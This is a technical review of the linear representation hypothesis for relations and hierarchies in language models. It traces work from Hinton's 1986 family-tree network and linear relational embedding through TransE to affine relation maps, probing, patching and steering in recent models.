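# Linear representation of relations and hierarchies in language models

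## Relations, hierarchies and the meanings of "linear"

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To predict well, it has to get relations right, such as that Paris is the capital of France, that a spaniel is a kind of dog, or that Beth is Alice's daughter. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, want to know how the numbers a network computes represent these relations. A popular answer, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that concepts are directions in a vector space and combine mostly by addition. The hypothesis became popular recently. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

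Relations are a hard case for linear representation because they run one way (Alice is Beth's mother, and Beth is not Alice's) and chain together into hierarchies such as family trees. The example throughout is one small family: "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol."

### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an initial vector for each, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that the model computes for one token at one layer is an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds something to the vector that came before. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the activation at layer $\ell$ is

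$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The feed-forward part works on each token separately, and attention moves information between tokens. The model computes a key and a value from every activation, and a query from the current token's activation. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of its value the model adds to the current token's vector. So when a question about Beth follows the family description, the question's tokens can get information from the description only through the keys and values computed at the description's tokens.

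Attention gives each token information only from itself and earlier tokens. The activation on "Alice" therefore cannot reflect that she has a daughter called Beth, because that name comes later. The model can record the link at the token "Beth" at the earliest. Only the last token has access to the whole prompt, and the model makes its prediction there. It multiplies the final activation at that token by a large matrix to get one score per token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. After "Beth's mother is", a model that has processed the description correctly will give "Alice" a higher probability than "Carol". Most experiments on stated relations compare numbers like these.

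### Triples and their logic

A relation triple consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Alice, has daughter, Beth). Useful vocabulary for the logic of triples comes from work on knowledge graphs, which are databases of such triples. *RotatE* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a method for learning vectors for the entries of a knowledge graph, defines two of the properties that matter here. One relation is the inverse of another if it holds whenever the other holds with subject and object exchanged. A relation is a composition of two others if it holds between x and z whenever the first holds between x and some y and the second holds between that y and z.

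The example has both an inverse and a composition. Since Alice is a woman, (Alice, has daughter, Beth) gives the inverse triple (Beth, has mother, Alice). Carol's mother is Beth and Beth's mother is Alice, so composition gives (Carol, has grandmother, Alice), which does not appear in the text.

A relation is transitive if composing it with itself yields the same relation. "Has ancestor" is transitive, and so, for most purposes, are "is part of" and "is a kind of", but "has mother" is not, since Alice is not Carol's mother. Hierarchies usually involve both a one-step relation, such as "has mother", and a transitive relation that covers any number of steps. An item's depth is the number of steps from it up to the top, so Alice has depth 0, Beth 1 and Carol 2.

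Relations also differ in how many objects they allow. "Has daughter" is one-to-many because if Alice had a second daughter, Dora, the same subject and relation would have two correct objects. "Has mother" is many-to-one. This difference determines which kinds of vector arithmetic can represent a relation.

### Facts from training and facts from the prompt

A language model can answer "trumpet" when asked which instrument Miles Davis played, even if the prompt doesn't contain the answer, because it learned this fact in training and stores it in its weights. According to earlier work summarised in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023), the feed-forward layers add what the model has learned about him to the activation on "Miles Davis", and about halfway through the layers that one vector contains enough information to answer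 the question.

The model can only get the answer to "Who is Beth's mother?" from the prompt, so the answer is a stated fact. The link the model makes between a name and what the prompt says about it is a binding. A fact can also be both stated in the prompt and stored in the weights. If a prompt mentions that Prince William's father is Charles, a correct answer could come from the prompt or from memory, and the answer alone does not show which.

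Tests with invented people show that some language models can infer relationships they have not memorised. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, drew new names for every trial and in some trials used random three-letter strings, which carry none of the associations of ordinary names. Among the 11 models they tested, the sufficiently large ones still inferred unstated relationships in most settings. Because the people were invented, the models could not have memorised how they were related. The models still needed general knowledge about families from their training, such as what a daughter is or that a mother's mother is a grandmother.

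### Four claims under one name

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects, and that evidence for one claim need not support another. Four claims matter for relations. Below, $h_{\text{Alice}}$, $h_{\text{Beth}}$ and $h_{\text{Carol}}$ are the activations on the three names at a chosen layer.

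The most modest is that a linear probe can read a property from an activation. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus a constant. For depth, the claim would be that some fixed weights $w$ and constant $c$ give

$$w \cdot h_{\text{Alice}} + c \approx 0, \qquad w \cdot h_{\text{Beth}} + c \approx 1, \qquad w \cdot h_{\text{Carol}} + c \approx 2$$

and that the same weights work for families the probe has never met. If so, activations vary with depth in a regular way. Nothing follows about how to get from a mother's vector to her daughter's, or about whether the model itself ever consults this information. The result also depends on how one defines the property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello: probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece scored 62 to 75%, while probes for "mine" or "yours"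 reached 99%.

A bolder claim is that a relation is a fixed offset, the same vector $v$ for every pair it connects:

$$h_{\text{Beth}} - h_{\text{Alice}} \approx v, \qquad h_{\text{Carol}} - h_{\text{Beth}} \approx v$$

This geometry underlies the well-known observation that the step from "king" to "queen" resembles the step from "man" to "woman". If the step from mother to daughter were likewise a fixed vector $v$, inverse and composed relations would follow from vector arithmetic. The step from daughter to mother would be $-v$, and the step from grandmother to granddaughter would be $2v$.

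Representing a relation as a fixed offset has serious limits, though. Suppose Alice's daughters are Beth and Dora. Both must then be at $h_{\text{Alice}} + v$, so they have the same vector. Transitive relations cause a worse problem. If $v$ stands for "has descendant", then Beth is at $h_{\text{Alice}} + v$ and Carol at $h_{\text{Beth}} + v$, but Carol is Alice's descendant too and must also be at $h_{\text{Alice}} + v$. The only solution is $v = 0$, which puts the whole family at one point, as Song, Luo and Huang (2021) point out in *Rot-Pro*. Their argument concerns knowledge-graph methods that rely on the offset alone, applied to the entire vector. A language model could keep an approximate offset in a subspace (a smaller set of dimensions) and distinguish the sisters in the rest, so the argument limits what an offset can represent by itself but does not rule one out.

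Multiplying by a matrix first gives more room. The claim that a relation is an affine map is

$$h_{\text{Beth}} \approx W h_{\text{Alice}} + b, \qquad h_{\text{Carol}} \approx W h_{\text{Beth}} + b$$

with one matrix $W$ and one vector $b$ for "has daughter". The fixed offset is the case where $W$ leaves everything unchanged. A general matrix can also throw information away, and that helps: the map for "has mother" can discard whatever distinguishes Beth from Dora and send both to Alice. Song and colleagues show that a projection, a matrix that has no further effect when applied a second time, can accommodate a transitive relation without collapsing the items in it. One-to-many relations remain awkward, because a map returns one output per input and Alice has two daughters.

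Applying the map twice, $W(W h_{\text{Alice}} + b) + b$, can take Alice to Carol only if the mother and daughter vectors come from the same place in the model. Hernandez and colleagues estimate maps modelled on linear relational embedding, an older trained scheme. Their maps start from the subject's activation at an intermediate layer and end at the last layer, where the model is about to produce the object's name, so the output is not a valid input for a second application. Even an accurate map would not show that the model performs this multiplication anywhere, because $W$ and $b$ summarise the combined effect of many layers, most of them nonlinear.

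The remaining claim is about a single activation and how it is put together. Here the activation on a name is the sum of one part for the name and one part for the role, meaning the entity's place in the stated relations whoever fills it:

$$h_{\text{Beth}} \approx \text{name}(\text{Beth}) + \text{role}(\text{middle})$$

Qin and colleagues report evidence for this form and identify a testable consequence. If the name and role parts simply add, then moving a person from the top of the family to the middle changes the activation by the same vector regardless of the name, and the four combinations of two names with two roles form a parallelogram. The vectors for top, middle and bottom could still lie anywhere, evenly spaced or not, so names and roles could add perfectly in a model where "has daughter" is neither an offset nor an affine map.

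Having a separate sum for each token helps, because a single vector that just added Alice and Beth together could not show who is whose mother, since addition ignores order. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck, which would have the same sum. Their simplest remedy is to transform each item with a different matrix before adding, giving $Ax + By$, so that the matrix marks the item's position.

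### Probing, patching and steering

To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activations, labels each with the property of interest, and fits the weights. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on activations held back from the fitting. Even a probe that scores well may have memorised which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, a control task with random labels. A probe that does equally well on the random labels has learned the words rather than the property.

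In the family example, Carol has the greatest depth and also comes last in the text, so a probe that detected only word order would appear to measure depth perfectly. If the sentences are reordered ("Beth has daughter Carol; Alice has daughter Beth"), depth no longer matches word order.

Patching tests whether editing a representation causes the model's answer to change. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies selected activations from one run into the other, and lets the model continue. Qin and colleagues pair the Alice family with "Daisy has daughter Eve; Eve has daughter Fiona" and replace Beth's activation, where Beth is first mentioned, with Eve's. Then they ask the model who Eve's mother is. If Eve's activation carries a tag with her mother's name, the model should answer "Daisy". If it carries Eve's name and a role that any name could fill, the model should answer "Alice".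 The same method works on keys and values.

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. The vector is typically the difference between activations on positive and negative examples of a concept, but it can also come from an affine map. Hernandez and colleagues invert their maps to find what to add to the activation on "Miles Davis" so that the model will name the guitar.

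### Decodable and causal

Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use. A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but an intervention is needed to test whether later layers use it.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained probes on Pythia, an older family of open models, at six sizes and eight points in training. The probes read their target almost perfectly from the earliest checkpoint onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activations had no effect distinguishable from that of adding random directions.

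That number is weaker evidence against steering in general than it looks, because a probe's weights and a steering vector are different kinds of object. Yao and colleagues show why. If one coordinate of the activation space is stretched tenfold, an offset between two activations grows tenfold along that coordinate, while a probe's weight there has to shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. So although both are lists of numbers of the same length, they need not point the same way. Wattenberg and Viégas speculate about a further reason. If attention copies information from one token to the next in transformed form, the same concept will exist in several versions, and the version that is easiest to read may not be the one that later layers use.

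In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe that separates true from false statements in the model Gemma-2-9B. They broke the activations into many smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer in up to 27% of cases. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily changed the answer in 6% of cases, and removing random features changed it in 1%. The gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5% when the features were chosen on one half of the data and tested on the other, so the ordering seems more reliable than the size of the gap.

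Conversely, a failed probe doesn't prove that a model ignores what an activation contains. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, patching certain middle-layer activations changed the predicted count even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

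## Family trees as vectors and matrices, 1986 to 2013

Family trees were a test problem for neural networks long before large language models existed. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two of them, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Twelve relations connect the people: father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece. The network receives a person and a relation, such as Colin and "has aunt", and has to complete the triple.

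### Features that nobody specified

Hinton gave each person an input unit that is 1 when the question is about that person and 0 otherwise, and did the same for each relation. Any two people are equally different in this code, so the input does not show that Colin and Charlotte are siblings. The 24 person units feed a layer of only six units, the relation units feed six others, and two further layers lead to 24 outputs, one per person. Each unit after the inputs squashes a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, so the network is not linear.

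The two trees give 104 answerable questions. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them and examined the weights leading into the six person units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded generation, with the middle generation at an intermediate level, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data did not label any of these properties. The generation unit is an early example of depth represented as a single graded quantity, which is what a linear probe for depth is designed to detect.

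Most of the other units ignored nationality, so counterparts in the two families had similar codes, and what the network learned about one family could carry over to the other. None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that each of the twelve relation words already fixes the sex of the answer, so the sex of the person in the question is redundant.

Hinton held back four questions from training, and the network answered all four correctly in one run and three in another. Eight answers are a small sample, but a method that relied on direct correlations between inputs and outputs would do badly on these questions, because in training the person in each one never occurs with the correct answer and does occur with other people. Hinton thought the network used small rules about features. For example, if the person is old and the relation connects people of the same age,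 the answer is old. Several such rules together can identify one person.

The network's code for people was less useful for chaining relations. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) point out in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* that the features the network learns for a person in the question need not match those it learns for a person in the answer. They also report that the network generalised poorly when more than four triples were missing.

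### One vector per person, one matrix per relation

Linear relational embedding, their replacement, gives each person one vector, whether that person is the subject or the object, and gives each relation a square matrix. To answer a question, it multiplies the subject's vector by the relation's matrix and looks for the nearest person:

$$R_{\text{aunt}}\,v_{\text{Colin}} \approx v_{\text{Jennifer}}$$

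Training adjusts all the vectors and matrices together. The obvious objective, to make the squared distance between the two sides as small as possible, fails because the vectors or matrices can all shrink to zero, which makes every distance zero. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore maximise the probability of the correct person relative to everyone else:

$$G = \sum_{(a,R,b)} \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{e^{-\lVert Ra-b\rVert^2}}{\sum_i e^{-\lVert Ra-v_i\rVert^2}}$$

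Here $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of the subject and object, the sum in the denominator runs over all the people, and $K$ is the number of correct answers to the question. The objective improves when $Ra$ moves towards $b$ and away from the other people's vectors. Dividing by $K$ makes equal probabilities the target when several answers are correct.

Paccanaro and Hinton count Colin's two aunts, Jennifer and Margaret, as two triples, which gives 112 triples in the two family trees. With only three numbers per person, their method answered correctly when they held back 12 triples, even when these included both triples about Colin's aunts. It had to learn both the meaning of "aunt" and the positions of Colin, Jennifer and Margaret in the tree from the remaining triples.

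A later version could also answer "don't know". In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts from Relational Data*, Paccanaro trained the vectors and matrices on 88 triples and used 12 other triples and 12 unanswerable questions to set the threshold for "don't know". The system then responded correctly to all 288 combinations of a person and a relation.

This is good evidence that linear maps can represent a family tree in very few dimensions. Because the method allows only linear maps, it is weaker evidence about what networks learn without that restriction. The method also has no vector for a person it has not trained on. When Paccanaro left his own father out of a larger tree, the method could place him from one triple stating whose father he was, but only after 80 more rounds of training. A language model that reads about an invented family has to represent its members without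 any change to its weights.

### Composition by multiplication

Because subjects and objects share one set of vectors, the result of one multiplication can be the input to the next. A toy version of the Alice family, with Dora as Beth's sister, shows what happens. Give each person a dimension of her own, in the order Alice, Beth, Carol, Dora, so that Alice is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Dora is (0, 0, 0, 1). The matrix $M$ for "has mother" then has a 1 wherever the column is a daughter and the row is her mother:

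$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying Carol's vector by $M$ gives Beth's vector, and multiplying Beth's or Dora's vector by $M$ gives Alice's. Multiplying $M$ by itself gives $M^2$, which has a single 1, in Carol's column and Alice's row, and zeros everywhere else. So $M^2$ is the matrix for "has maternal grandmother".

In the toy example, $M$ lands exactly on the right person. The objective $G$ only requires $Ra$ to be much closer to the right vector than to any other, and the remaining error can spoil the next step. Sutskever and Hinton ran into this problem in *Using matrices to model symbolic relationships* (2008), which used matrices for objects as well as relations so that a relation could itself be the answer to a question. Multiplying the matrices for "plus" and 3, for instance, should give the matrix for "+3". When they trained with $G$,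 the product did little better than chance as a substitute for "+3" in actual sums. They then trained these triples to minimise the squared distance between the product and the matrix for "+3". This brought the two very close, and the product often worked as a substitute.

They tried the same thing on the family trees. They removed every fact about who anyone's father was, and told the system only that "has father" and "has mother" are counterparts, as "has brother" and "has sister" are. In four of five runs it answered all 12 questions about fathers correctly, and in the other run it got all 12 wrong.

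Composing relations can also give an answer that is almost right. When Paccanaro and Hinton trained linear relational embedding on a real family of 49 people, nearly all its mistakes came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which counts a man as his own brother. They took this to illustrate what goes wrong without an explicit mechanism for variable binding (keeping track of which individual fills which place).

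The same multiplication can encode a whole hierarchy in one vector. Paccanaro and Hinton, in *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, represented four-word sentences as trees, with two words in the noun phrase and two in the verb phrase. One matrix, $C_1$, marks a left branch and another, $C_2$, a right branch, so the vector for the whole sentence is

$$C_1C_1w_1 + C_1C_2w_2 + C_2C_1w_3 + C_2C_2w_4$$

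Each word's contribution depends on its path to the top of the tree, so "girl" adds a different vector as the subject than as the object, even though addition ignores order. After training on a small set of sentences, the system could encode and decode every sentence that fitted the training pattern, and no others.

### Relations as offsets

A matrix for 50-dimensional vectors contains 2,500 numbers, whereas an offset contains 50. Interest in offsets grew after *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) reported that each relationship had a characteristic offset between word vectors in the input layer of language models. In the standard demonstration, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". Nobody had trained the vectors to do this, so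 the result is more relevant to language models than the success of a method with linear maps built in.

Critics objected that the analogy test also depends on how close the words already are to each other. If "king" and "queen" are close together and the step from "man" to "woman" is short, adding that step to "king" will give a point near "queen" even if the step from "king" to "queen" points in a rather different direction.

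Also in 2013, Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, built the offset into a method for completing knowledge graphs, which they called TransE. Each entity and each relation has one vector, and the score of a triple is the distance by which the offset misses:

$$d(s+r,\,o)=\lVert s+r-o\rVert$$

where $s$, $r$ and $o$ are the vectors of subject, relation and object, and a low score means that the triple is plausible. In training, the method replaces the subject or the object of a true triple with a random entity and compares the scores. The loss for the pair is

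$$\max\bigl(0,\;\gamma+d(s+r,o)-d(s'+r,o')\bigr)$$

so the method changes nothing once the true triple beats the corrupted one by the margin $\gamma$. It also keeps every entity's vector at length 1, since otherwise it could reduce the loss just by making the vectors longer.

Bordes and colleagues designed TransE mainly to represent hierarchies. They pictured a tree drawn on paper, with each child one step below its parent and siblings side by side. They tested the model on WordNet, a database of word meanings with relations such as "kind of" and "has part". TransE ranked the correct entity in the top ten of about 41,000 in 89% of cases, but the mean rank was 251, so the average rank in the other 11% must have been worse than 2,000.

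A rival method with two matrices per relation reached 81%, even though it can represent anything that TransE can. On a second database, Freebase, it also did worse than TransE on the triples used for training, so it probably scored lower because its matrices were harder to train. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether the relations themselves are offsets.

### Two daughters, one answer

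Alice has two daughters, Beth and Dora, and the three have vectors $a$, $b$ and $d$. If "has daughter" is an exact offset $v$, then $b=a+v=d$, so the sisters have the same vector. The inverse relation, "has mother", is the offset $-v$, and $b-v=a=d-v$ again gives $b=d$. So an exact offset cannot represent the parent relation in either direction while keeping siblings distinct.

A matrix $M$ can represent the upward direction exactly, because $Mb=Md=a$ requires only that $M$ discard the difference $b-d$. But $M$ must keep some other differences. If Dora has a daughter, that daughter's vector and her cousin Carol's must still differ after one multiplication by $M$, because they have different mothers, and be equal after the second, because they have the same grandmother. Like the offset, the matrix fails in the downward direction because it has only one output for Alice. The affine maps that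 later researchers found inside language models have the same limitation.

Paccanaro and Hinton had to allow for this in training. In their later version they gradually reduced the influence of the denominator in $G$, so that $Ra$ would land exactly on $b$. For one-to-many relations they could not reduce it all the way, because some of the vectors would have merged. Vectors had already merged when they used only two dimensions for a version of the trees that left out people's sex. Colin and his sister Charlotte got the same vector, so the system made each their own sibling, and it made 14 errors on the 112 triples.

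The problem is much milder if the system scores candidates instead of requiring the output to equal one of them. Suppose the paper tree has Alice at (0, 0), Beth at (−1, −3), Dora at (1, −3) and Carol, directly below Beth, at (−1, −6). The offset (0, −3) takes Alice to a point midway between her daughters, at distance 1 from each and at least 3 from Alice and Carol. The reverse offset takes Beth to (−1, 0), where Alice is the nearest person. Both directions work, and the sisters still have different positions.

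Matrices benefit in the same way. In the toy family, the matrix for "has daughter" is $M$ with its rows and columns exchanged. It takes Alice to (0, 1, 0, 1), the sum of Beth and Dora, which is equally close to both and further from everyone else. Sutskever and Hinton note that an output equidistant from all the correct answers is best under this kind of objective. In Paccanaro and Hinton's trained system, the output for Colin's aunts was 1.61 from Jennifer, 1.65 from Margaret and 3.06 from the next closest person.

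A ranking alone does not show where the correct answers stop, so the system needs either a threshold or the number of answers in advance. The score also depends on how researchers treat other correct answers. If the test triple is (Alice, has daughter, Beth) and Alice's other daughter Dora ranks higher, a simple count penalizes the system for placing a correct answer above Beth. Bordes and colleagues removed the other correct answers before ranking, and without that correction the 89% on WordNet would have been 75%.

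Paccanaro reports that, given enough dimensions, some set of vectors and matrices satisfies any collection of two-place relations. The toy family suggests why. With one dimension per person, each matrix is a table of who is related to whom. Such a table cannot generalise, because learning who Carol's mother is changes nothing about anyone else. Sutskever and Hinton make the same point about high-dimensional versions in general. The method generalises when it has few dimensions and must reuse features such as generation and branch, but siblings' vectors crowd together under the same conditions. Later work on hierarchies tries to avoid the crowding by giving each item a region, such as a cone that contains all its descendants.

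For offsets, scoring candidates leaves another weakness in place. When the entity vectors have length 1 and the distance is the ordinary one, the ranking of triples with a given relation depends only on

$$s\cdot o + r\cdot o - r\cdot s$$

Each term in TransE's score involves at most two of the three vectors, so the relation cannot change how well a particular subject and object fit together, as a matrix $R$ can through a term such as $o\cdot Rs$. Bordes and colleagues gave this limitation as the reason TransE fell short of the best methods on Kinships, a small data set.

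## Recalled facts as affine maps, from 2023

A language model computes over many layers to complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Hernandez and colleagues asked whether, for a fixed relation, this computation behaves like a single affine map from subject to object. Linear relational embedding had such maps built in, but in a language model they would have to arise without being designed.

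### Reading a map off the model's derivatives

The input to the map is the subject's activation $s$ at the last token of the name ("Davis"), taken from a layer that Hernandez and colleagues choose separately for each relation. The output $o$ is the last-layer activation at the final token of the prompt. They treat all the computation in between, including the effect of the words "plays the", as one function, $o = F(s)$.

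$F$ is far from linear, but any smooth function looks linear close to a given point. Its slope there is the Jacobian $J$, a matrix of first derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the output changes as the $j$-th number of the input changes. Near a known subject $s_0$,

$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + J(s - s_0) = Js + \bigl(F(s_0) - Js_0\bigr)$$

So far this is only calculus. The claim about language models is that one matrix and one constant vector will serve for all the subjects of a relation, including those far from $s_0$. Hernandez and colleagues take eight known facts, compute the Jacobian and the constant for each, and average them:

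$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\bigr)$$

Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven facts, which indicate what sort of answer to give. The main difference from a probe is that nothing is trained. The researchers only compute derivatives of the existing model.

The averaged matrix $W$ gets the directions of change in the output right but underestimates their size. In the four relations that Hernandez and colleagues checked, the real output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between subjects as $W$ predicted. They connect this with layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the model and hides changes in their size. To correct it, they multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$, set once per model.

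### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that activations had only two numbers and that the path from musician to instrument were $F(x, y) = (y, x^2)$. Miles Davis is at (1, 2), which gives the output (2, 1) for "trumpet". Cat Stevens is at (3, 1), which gives (1, 9) for "guitar". The Jacobian of this function depends on $x$, so it differs between the two men:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2x&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Davis}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{Stevens}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\6&0\end{pmatrix}$$

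The constants are $(2,1)-(2,2) = (0,-1)$ for Davis and $(1,9)-(1,18) = (0,-9)$ for Stevens. Averaging gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\4&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\-5\end{pmatrix}$$

The pianist Bill Evans, at (2, 3), was not used in the estimate. The real function sends his vector to (3, 4), the vector for "piano". The map sends it to (3, 8) + (0, −5) = (3, 3). This is slightly off, but if the model outputs the instrument with the nearest vector, the map still gives "piano", since "trumpet" is more than twice as far away as "piano". For a musician at (6, 1), the map would be badly wrong, giving (1, 19) instead of (1, 36).

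The map can also be inverted. To make the toy model answer "trumpet" for Evans, the output has to change by $(2,1)-(3,4) = (-1,-3)$. Multiplying this by the inverse of $W$ gives the required input change, (−0.75, −1), which moves Evans to (1.25, 2), close to Davis. The real function sends that point to about (2, 1.56), where the nearest instrument is the trumpet.

The 2023 experiments score each of these two uses. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map's top answer matches the model's. Causality is the share of edits after which the model's top answer is the intended new object. Both scores count only the first token of the answer. In a real model, $W$ has thousands of columns, and many of its directions carry mostly noise, which a full inverse would amplify. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert only the strongest directions.

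### Which relations have an affine map

They tested 47 relations with more than 10,000 facts, including factual relations such as a country's capital and linguistic ones such as an adjective's comparative. The models were GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, all small by current standards, and they counted only facts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 59% and causality 81%. Faithfulness would still have averaged 17% with $\beta$ set to zero, which makes the map give the same answer for every subject.

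Nearly half of the relations had a faithfulness above 60%, and Hernandez and colleagues describe the maps for 48% of them as robust. The spread is wide, as these results for GPT-J show:

| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective to its comparative | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Country to its capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Object to its broader class | 10 | 85% | 93% |
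| City to its country | 21 | 44% | 89% |
| Landmark to its country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Person to mother | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| Person to father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 6% | 31% |

A fixed offset, estimated as the average of $o - s$, matched the model less often than the full affine map in every category of relation. The affine maps also did much worse when applied to the subject's initial vector, before any layer had added information about the subject.

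Parents are among the relations that the maps approximate worst. GPT-J could name about 206 of 991 fathers and 183 of 994 mothers, and even on those the maps seldom gave the same answer. Each person has only one mother and one father, so the failures can't be explained by questions with several right answers. The scoring was also lenient, because the 968 fathers share only 400 different first tokens and a wrong name could pass as correct. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the failures cluster where the answers are names of people or companies, and suggest that such sets are too large for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. The linear maps that worked on Hinton's family trees only had to pick out one of 24 people.

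Causality is higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, partly because Hernandez and colleagues chose the layer and the number of inverted directions to make the edits work as well as possible. A successful edit is also easier to achieve than a faithful prediction, since it can work by pushing the activation well into the region where the model gives the new answer, even if the map predicts poorly for other subjects. The 39% for mothers is therefore weak evidence that "has mother" is an affine map in GPT-J.

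### Concept directions from inverted maps

The inverse can do more than swap one answer for another. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use it to find concept directions. Their concepts are a relation together with an object, such as "located in France". They take the activations of the object "France" from several prompts, send each one back through the inverted map, average the results and scale the average to length one:

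$$v_{\text{France}} \propto \text{mean}\bigl[W^{\dagger}(o - b)\bigr]$$

Here $W^{\dagger}$ is the inverse of $W$ restricted to its strongest directions. In the toy example, it maps the vector (1, 9) for "guitar" back to (3.5, 1), close to Cat Stevens at (3, 1). The resulting direction can then serve as a classifier. To guess which country a city is in, one takes the dot product of the city's activation with each country's direction and picks the country with the largest result.

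Chanin and colleagues no longer needed the map to predict the model's next token, so they could take the object's activation from an earlier layer and average it over all the object's tokens. A method that uses only the first token cannot distinguish "Bill Gates" from "Bill of Rights". On Llama2-7b, Chanin and colleagues' directions classified 81% of test subjects correctly, against 73% for a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear probe. Edits with their directions succeeded in 78% of cases, against 69% with the probe's.

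The better classification came mostly from the choice of object activations, and the better edits came from inverting the map. When Chanin and colleagues went back to taking these activations from the last layer and the first token, accuracy on Llama2-7b fell to 74%, about the level of the ordinary probe, while the edits worked as well as before. We would expect this if a probe picks up whatever correlates with a concept, while the Jacobian captures what affects the output. The test of the edits was also easier than in the earlier work. Chanin and colleagues changed the subject's activation at every layer, and counted an edit as a success whenever the new object became more probable than the old one.

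The method needs several subjects that share an object, so Chanin and colleagues left out one-to-one relations such as capital cities. Parenthood is nearly as hard to use, because most mothers in such data have only one child, and a concept like "has mother Princess Diana" has only two members.

### Frequency and prominence

Facts about capitals and facts about fathers appear in training text at different rates. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in that text. It used the factual relations from the 2023 data and mainly the OLMo models, which have public training text and are available at several stages of training. The success of edits correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of the average number of co-occurrences in a relation, compared with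 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone.

Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time on average above a threshold of about 1,100 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The threshold held even at the earliest stage tested, after 41 billion of some two trillion training tokens, which suggests that exposure to the particular facts matters more than how much training the model has had overall. Parents of well-known people often fall far below these thresholds. The name of Will Smith's mother, Caroline Bright, occurs 48 times in total in GPT-J's training text.

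Merullo and colleagues observed these frequencies rather than setting them, so something else correlated with frequency could be responsible. One candidate is how well the model knows the facts, because edit success also correlated with accuracy, at 0.74. A few relations separate accuracy from frequency. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly in 84% of cases, but edits succeeded in only 44%, and the stars and constellations had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The model evidently recalls these facts in a way that a single affine map does not capture.

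Their study also shows a weakness in the 2023 data. They left out the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. Hernandez and colleagues had reported a faithfulness of 56% for this relation, but always answering "Antarctica" would probably have done better.

A later explanation concerns what the model associates with a subject before it reads any relation. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) estimated Jacobians from prompts of the form "France is known for", using other subjects of the same type. They applied these Jacobians to the difference between one subject's activation and those of the others, to bring out what is distinctive about that subject, and converted the result into a ranking of the vocabulary. Then they checked how high the model's answer for a relation ranked,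 such as "Paris" for France. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, the typical rank correlated at 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own affine map. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject.

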